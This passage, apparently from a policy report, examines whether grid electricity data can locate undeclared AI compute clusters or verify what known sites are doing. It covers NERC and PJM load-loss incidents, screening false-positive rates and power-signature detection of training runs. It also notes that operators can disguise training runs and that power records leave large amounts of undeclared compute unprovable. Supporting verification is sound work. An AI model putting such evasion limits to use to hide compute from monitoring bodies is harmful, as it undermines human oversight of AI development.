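The data centres' own control systems, not the utility, took them off grid power. When the voltage dipped, these systems switched to the batteries and generators that protect the servers from power failures. With so much demand gone, the grid had too much power. Voltage in the area rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off capacitor banks, which normally hold the voltage up. According to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, most of the load did not return for hours.

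Investigators learned the reason for the slow return only by talking to the data centres' operators. NERC explained in its incident review of January 2025 that several automatic attempts to reconnect the faulty line had each caused a new voltage dip. Some data centres' backup systems were set to count the dips, a setting that no application form had covered. After three dips within a minute, the systems moved the servers to backup power and kept them there until someone reset the equipment by hand.

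The average drop of 25 MW per site is half of NERC's proposed threshold, so a register that started at 50 MW might have omitted many of the data centres involved in the incident that led NERC to study these loads. This isn't certain, because a site that lost 25 MW may have had a much larger connection or kept part of its load on the grid. NERC could settle the question by publishing how many of the 60 sites would meet its August criteria.

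### The PJM incident of July 2026

A larger incident followed in the same part of Virginia on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents the preliminary findings of PJM and Dominion Energy. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve holding it. The sleeve had apparently overheated because of incorrectly tightened bolts. The line's protection worked as designed and cleared the fault within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or about a twentieth of a second.

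Data centres disconnected anyway, and Dominion's timeline shows a first loss of 2,970 MW, which raised the voltage. The high voltage caused other data centres to switch to backup power, which took another 1,099 MW off the grid. PJM's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092, and operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes. Customers returned to the grid within half an hour.

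PJM describes it as the largest event of this kind in its history. It was about two and a half times the size of either the 2024 incident or another in the same area in February 2025. Early reports put the loss lower. Power Magazine, for example, reported more than 3,000 MW.

The preliminary findings contain three measurements of the loss:

| Measurement | Load lost (MW) |
|---|---|
| Fall in demand across PJM's whole region | 3,779 |
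| Fall in demand in Dominion's zone | 3,869 |
| Dominion's two waves added together | 4,069 |

Some difference is normal, because other customers' demand also changes from minute to minute and some data centres may have come back before others left. The times don't match well either. PJM shows the full 3,779 MW drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave in Dominion's timeline. The highest and lowest measurements differ by 290 MW, as much as 29 clusters of 10 MW would use. The totals are therefore too imprecise to reveal a missing cluster, even though two organisations studied the same minute of data.

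Wharton does not give the number of data centres. There would have been about 150 at the 2024 average of 25 MW, or about 75 at 50 MW each. Dominion gives the maximum load of the two areas, or "load pockets", where they were, which is 4,247.6 MW for Loudoun County and 2,186.2 MW for Prince William. The loss in Dominion's zone equalled about 60 percent of those two maximums combined. The other 40 percent was either not in use that morning or stayed connected, so the incident provided no new information about a large part of even the known load.

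Dominion found from recordings of the fault that a data centre had fed current back into the damaged line, apparently on three occasions. The data centre's equipment was acting as a power source while the utility was trying to isolate the line.

### What operators were missing

The board of NERC (2026) noted in a resolution that planning studies had not predicted the losses of computing load that had occurred since 2022. A study could miss such losses because the data centres weren't in the model, or because they were in it but behaved differently from what the engineers had assumed.

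The second explanation fits Virginia much better. Dominion serves and meters these customers and can state each pocket's maximum load to a tenth of a megawatt, but it did not know that so many customers would drop off the grid at the same time. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the July order described earlier, cites NERC's reviews of the 2024 incident and of similar behaviour by cryptocurrency mines as part of the case for new standards.

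So the incidents are evidence that a utility can have a complete set of accounts and still lack basic facts about the equipment behind the meters, not that thousands of megawatts of data centres were hidden from the grid. An AI monitoring body that received only names, addresses and megawatts would lack the same facts.

#### Using a fault to check a list

A fault can still help to find individual sites that are not on a list. In the earlier example, a substation supplies 38 MW, of which a data centre uses 10 MW. If a nearby fault made the data centre switch to its batteries, the load on its feeder would fall by about 10 MW within seconds and come back later in large steps. If the utility's records showed only warehouses and shops on that feeder, its engineers would have good reason to visit.

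They would need to rule out other explanations, since hospitals also switch to backup power and a voltage dip can stop factory motors. The method also depends on chance, because it works only for sites close enough to a fault to be affected by it. It doesn't work for a site that has no grid connection.

Lack of equipment is a more practical obstacle. NERC found few recordings of large loads during disturbances in its survey. Its draft standards include disturbance monitoring, but they would apply to the data centres on its register, which it already knows about. Recorders on a utility's own feeders would also cover smaller sites. The utility could start with the substations where demand has grown fastest.

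Grid incidents may also become less useful as evidence. NERC expects to add minimum requirements in 2027 for data centres to stay connected through voltage dips. If these work, a routine fault will no longer disconnect thousands of megawatts of demand, and engineers will have fewer sudden drops to compare with their lists. They would have to rely more on the ordinary pattern of a site's demand.

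## Studies of finding AI clusters from electricity data

Electricity data could help a monitoring body find an undeclared cluster among the grid's other customers, or work out what a known site is doing. The research so far is more encouraging about known sites. For unknown sites, the best published estimate is that detection becomes much harder below about 10 MW, and it comes mainly from a study of satellite images. None of the studies described here tested a search on real utility records.

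### Locating a site and classifying its use

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, made an early and fairly hopeful case for using electricity data. They class energy monitoring as a "national technical means", an arms-control term for a method a country can use without the other side's permission. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage, or use devices that measure activity on the grid. Analysts would then estimate a data centre's number of operations from the energy reaching it and check whether the site was larger than the agreement allowed.

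Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison used national totals, which can cast doubt on other national totals but can't show where a building is. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Their conversion also starts with the energy reaching one data centre, so someone must already have found that data centre.

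Baker and colleagues distinguish more clearly between the goal of verifying that known clusters have no undeclared uses and the goal of verifying that there are no undeclared clusters. They use power sensors for the first. Sensors inside a known data centre would help estimate how much computing its chips had done, and inspectors would check that the declared jobs accounted for nearly all of it. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*.

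They propose finding undeclared clusters through inspections, records of where chips went, whistleblowers and intelligence services, with satellite images as a supplement. They argue that computing can be accounted for less intrusively than electricity, which has many other uses. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore don't count this proposal among the five that would use power monitoring to find hidden sites.

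Scher and Thiergart use "power grid analysis" to mean surveillance of grids and off-grid generators for signs of a large AI data centre, and "power accounting" to mean comparing a declared data centre's actual draw with the draw expected from its chips. For example, a site that declares 10,000 H100s should need about 13 MW. If its meter shows 20 MW, the extra 7 MW could supply about 5,400 more H100s.

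The extra power could also supply ordinary servers. Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI and non-AI equipment. Separate meters for each type of equipment would make it easier. The utility's existing meter might be enough at a site with only one type.

### The flat load curve

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest searching utility records for sites with high, continuous demand that changes little between day and night. Such a site appears as a nearly flat line on a load curve, which plots demand over time.

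Utilities can measure how flat a customer's demand is with the *load factor*, which is average demand divided by peak demand. An office complex that draws 10 MW for 12 hours and 3 MW for the other 12 averages 6.5 MW, so its load factor is 0.65. A cluster that peaks at 10 MW and averages 9 MW has a load factor of 0.9. Utilities can calculate load factors from the interval meter data they already hold.

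A flat load curve narrows the search but doesn't identify an AI cluster, because other steady loads, such as cryptocurrency mines, have similar curves.

AI data centres may also be less steady than this description suggests. Their average power use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and Epoch AI attributes the gap partly to idle time. A screen that accepted only sites averaging more than 90 percent of capacity would miss many of them. It would miss fewer if it compared average use with the highest demand on the meter instead of the site's capacity. For example, a site built for 10 MW that averages 7 MW and never draws more than 8 MW uses 70 percent of its capacity but has a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of 0.88.

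The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue average nearly 160 MW of computing equipment. A 10 MW cluster with fewer users might stand idle more often, or it might run one long job without a break. Utilities could settle this by giving researchers anonymised load curves from known AI data centres of 1 to 50 MW.

### Detection at four sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a cluster can get before each detection method stops working. They consider four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. The table gives their ratings for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

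| H100-equivalents | Steady draw | Loads that look similar | Power monitoring | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cryptocurrency mines, smelters | Works | Works |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mines, paper mills, chemical plants, hospital campuses | Partly works | Works |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses | Partly works | Fails |
| 100 | 100 kW | Mid-sized commercial customers | Fails | Fails |

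The number of similar loads grows quickly as the cluster shrinks. At 100 kW, a cluster is hard to pick out among the millions of mid-sized commercial customers in the United States.

Power monitoring requires utilities to cooperate, whereas a foreign government can take satellite images without asking anyone. Utility data may also miss a site with its own generators. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat electricity data as a supplement to satellite images, useful for finding a cluster in an ordinary-looking building.

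The study concludes that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, primarily by satellite, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. It does not rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected.

#### Where the 10 MW figure comes from

The sharp change at 10 MW comes from the satellite evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten rate power monitoring the same at 1 MW and 10 MW because the number of steady loads that resemble a cluster increases gradually.

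Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample evidently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four small sites are also too few for a reliable error rate. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

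Data centres probably become easier to recognise from above at about 5 to 10 MW, because the recognisable ones usually have distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above about that size. A 10 MW AI data centre can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where such equipment is unusual. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW site can instead use air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel.

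The 10 MW figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for satellite images, but not a limit on what a utility can find. A utility could measure its own limit by removing the labels from the accounts of known data centres, running a screen on all its large customers, and counting how many of those data centres the screen finds at each size. It could also count the hospitals and paper mills that the screen wrongly flags.

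### How many false leads to expect

Undeclared clusters are a small fraction of steady loads, so even a good screen would mostly flag other sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 steady loads near 10 MW and one of them is an undeclared cluster. Assume also that a screen of meter data has a 90 percent chance of catching the cluster and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other loads. The screen would then wrongly flag about 50 sites.

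The screen would flag about 50 of the 999 innocent sites. Even if it caught the cluster, the cluster would be one of about 51 sites on the list. The chance that any particular flagged site was the cluster would be only 1.8 percent:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 49.95) = 0.018

A national regulator could write to 51 customers and visit any that gave unconvincing answers, but checking the same list would be much harder for an international inspectorate that had to negotiate each visit.

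#### Adding a second source

Satellite images can shorten a list of possible AI cluster sites drawn from electricity data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes them as an independent check, after finding that company announcements did not always match the activity visible at data centre sites. Its evidence comes from very large, known sites, so it gives little idea of how well images would work at 10 MW.

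Suppose that images have an 80 percent chance of detecting the cluster and wrongly flag 5 percent of other sites, and that the two methods' errors are unrelated. The monitoring body could investigate only the sites that both methods flag, or every site that either flags.

| Sites to investigate | Chance of catching the cluster | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is the cluster |
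|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by electricity data | 90% | 50 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both | 72% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Flagged by either | 98% | 97 | 1.0% |

Requiring both methods to agree removes 95 percent of the false leads but raises the chance of missing the cluster from 10 to 28 percent. A body with few inspectors might accept that risk. A body that considered even one missed cluster very dangerous would do better to investigate every site that either method flagged, if it could manage almost 100 visits.

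The improvement depends on the errors being unrelated. Electricity data and images could both wrongly flag a refrigerated warehouse, which has steady demand and large cooling equipment, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two sources as independent. If images wrongly flagged 40 percent of the false positives on the electricity list, 20 would remain instead of 2.5, and a site flagged by both sources would have only a 3.5 percent chance of being the cluster. Chip sales records might be a better second source in this respect, because a warehouse operator has little reason to buy thousands of AI chips.

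Better account records would help even without a second detection method. If the utility had already confirmed what 900 of the innocent customers did, only 99 innocent sites would be left to screen. The electricity screen would wrongly flag about five of them, and a flagged site would have a 15 percent chance of being the cluster. The chance of catching the cluster would stay at 90 percent, as long as nobody had mistakenly confirmed it as something else.

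Smaller clusters are harder to find even if the screen is just as accurate. With 20,000 steady loads near 1 MW, the screen would wrongly flag about 1,000 sites. Satellite images would probably do little to shorten that list, since Clymer's program missed all three data centres nearest that size.

### Recognising training at a known site

During the training of a large model, the chips usually alternate between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. Each cycle takes about a second. Ordinary utility meters average demand over several minutes, which hides this pattern.

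In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method for finding this rhythm in a whole facility's power draw. They tested it on simulated data centres in which one main job accounted for 90 percent of peak power and several small training jobs for the rest. The main job was either a large training run or inference (running finished models), and the task was to identify which from five minutes of readings.

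A test for one fixed frequency can miss runs because their rhythm drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can lengthen each round for minutes or hours. In the simulations, the better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59 percent of those with a slight drift.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a tracking technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves:

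1. The program cuts the readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame.
2. It considers possible paths through the frames. A path scores more if its frequencies stand out from the rest, and loses points whenever it jumps to a different frequency.
3. It reports training if the best path scores above a threshold, set so that only 1 percent of recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

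The tracker detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at every level of drift tested. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. Operators can also lower the detection rate by disguising their runs, though this usually has drawbacks for them.

A utility meter that averages over 15 minutes is 1,800 times too slow. The phasor measurement units that FERC has suggested for large loads in PJM's region typically report at least 30 times a second, which is fast enough. However, they would cover only sites above PJM's threshold.

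#### How far to trust the results

The detection rate has better support than the false-alarm rate. The simulated training pattern uses parameters from published measurements of chips and data centres, including a power drop of about 30 percent while the chips exchange results. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference pattern themselves and have not checked it against measured data. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the method will raise more false alarms. They plan to study real training on many chips with an external meter.

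Other regular activity can trigger the method, such as inference on large batches of requests or a power-management cycle observed on a single Nvidia A100 chip. A verifier could reduce these false positives by recording each site's power use during periods known to be free of training and listing the regular patterns that appear.

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a site without a large training run would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines evidence from successive periods. It raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

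#### From a list of suspects to a measurement

The method needs a meter at a site the verifier has already identified, so it can help establish what a site is doing but can't locate an unknown one. It could still be a useful second step in a search. In the earlier example, a utility could install a fast meter for a day at each of the 51 flagged sites. If the false-alarm rate from the simulations held, the chance of any false alarms among the 50 innocent sites would be less than one in ten.

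That rate might not hold, because the simulations covered only AI workloads and most of those sites would be factories, warehouses and hospitals. A negative result would not rule out a site either, since its chips might have been idle or running already trained models that day. A site visit would be more conclusive than this test.

A utility could also search for AI clusters by installing fast recorders on its feeders and looking for the rhythm in the combined demand of many customers. In the earlier substation example, a 10 MW cluster might add a swing of 2 to 3 MW every second to a total of 38 MW. It isn't known how often motors and other industrial equipment would produce a similar pattern, but a trial on feeders with and without a known AI data centre could measure this.

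### Why energy is a poor measure of computing

Recognising training does not settle how much computing a site has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the relationship as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A meter measures only total electricity use. The energy per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, where the chip stores them, and its operating voltage. Overhead, such as cooling and idle power, also varies. The same reading can therefore come from many operations that each use little energy or from fewer that each use more.

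They measured these ranges on A100 chips and calculated the most undeclared computing that a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, this was 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip performs less precise operations faster. It fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

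This is a problem for the conversion from energy to operations that Wasil and colleagues proposed, at least when the operator is dishonest. Converting megawatts to a number of chips still helps judge how large a site could be, but inspectors would need access to the workloads as well as the electricity meter to verify how much computing took place.

### Why optimists and sceptics disagree

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, presents a more optimistic view of electricity data. Large facilities need specialised infrastructure such as big transmission lines. Once a site's power use looks abnormally high, inspecting it should be straightforward. Electricity data is also generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments could share it more easily.

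Scher also wrote the more sceptical 2024 report with Thiergart. They advise governments to track AI chips from the factory rather than depend on finding secret data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think this is probably too little to reveal the site.

Much of the disagreement is about size. The transmission-line argument applies mainly to sites above 20 to 50 MW, where a connection to the transmission system becomes likely. Scher and Thiergart agree that detection may work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips (about 65 MW for H100s) matter. They worry about smaller sites because they expect training one model across many of them to become practical. The 2025 draft would start monitoring at 16 H100s, or about 20 kW for the servers, which is a thousandth of the size at which the transmission-line argument begins to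 apply. Power monitoring alone could not enforce that limit, and the draft also relies on chip inventories, satellites and inspections.

The other difference is how much cooperation each author expects. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on breaking an agreement, and such a government could also control what its utilities tell foreigners. A 6 MW load is hard to notice from outside the country, but the local utility has an account and a meter for the customer, and the load takes up about two-thirds of the planned capacity of a 12.47-kilovolt feeder. Scher and Thiergart accept that a focus on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation and suggest 1 MW as a possible threshold for a data centre registry.

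Sample checks against utility meters, as suggested earlier, would narrow this gap, but inspectors would also need to look for customers missing from the utility's accounts.

Tracking chips also leaves a role for electricity data, because many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that companies had acquired 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further research to trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, those would need 1,000 MW, as much as a hundred 10 MW clusters. If an agreement tracked all new chips, the search for hidden chips could focus on the existing ones.
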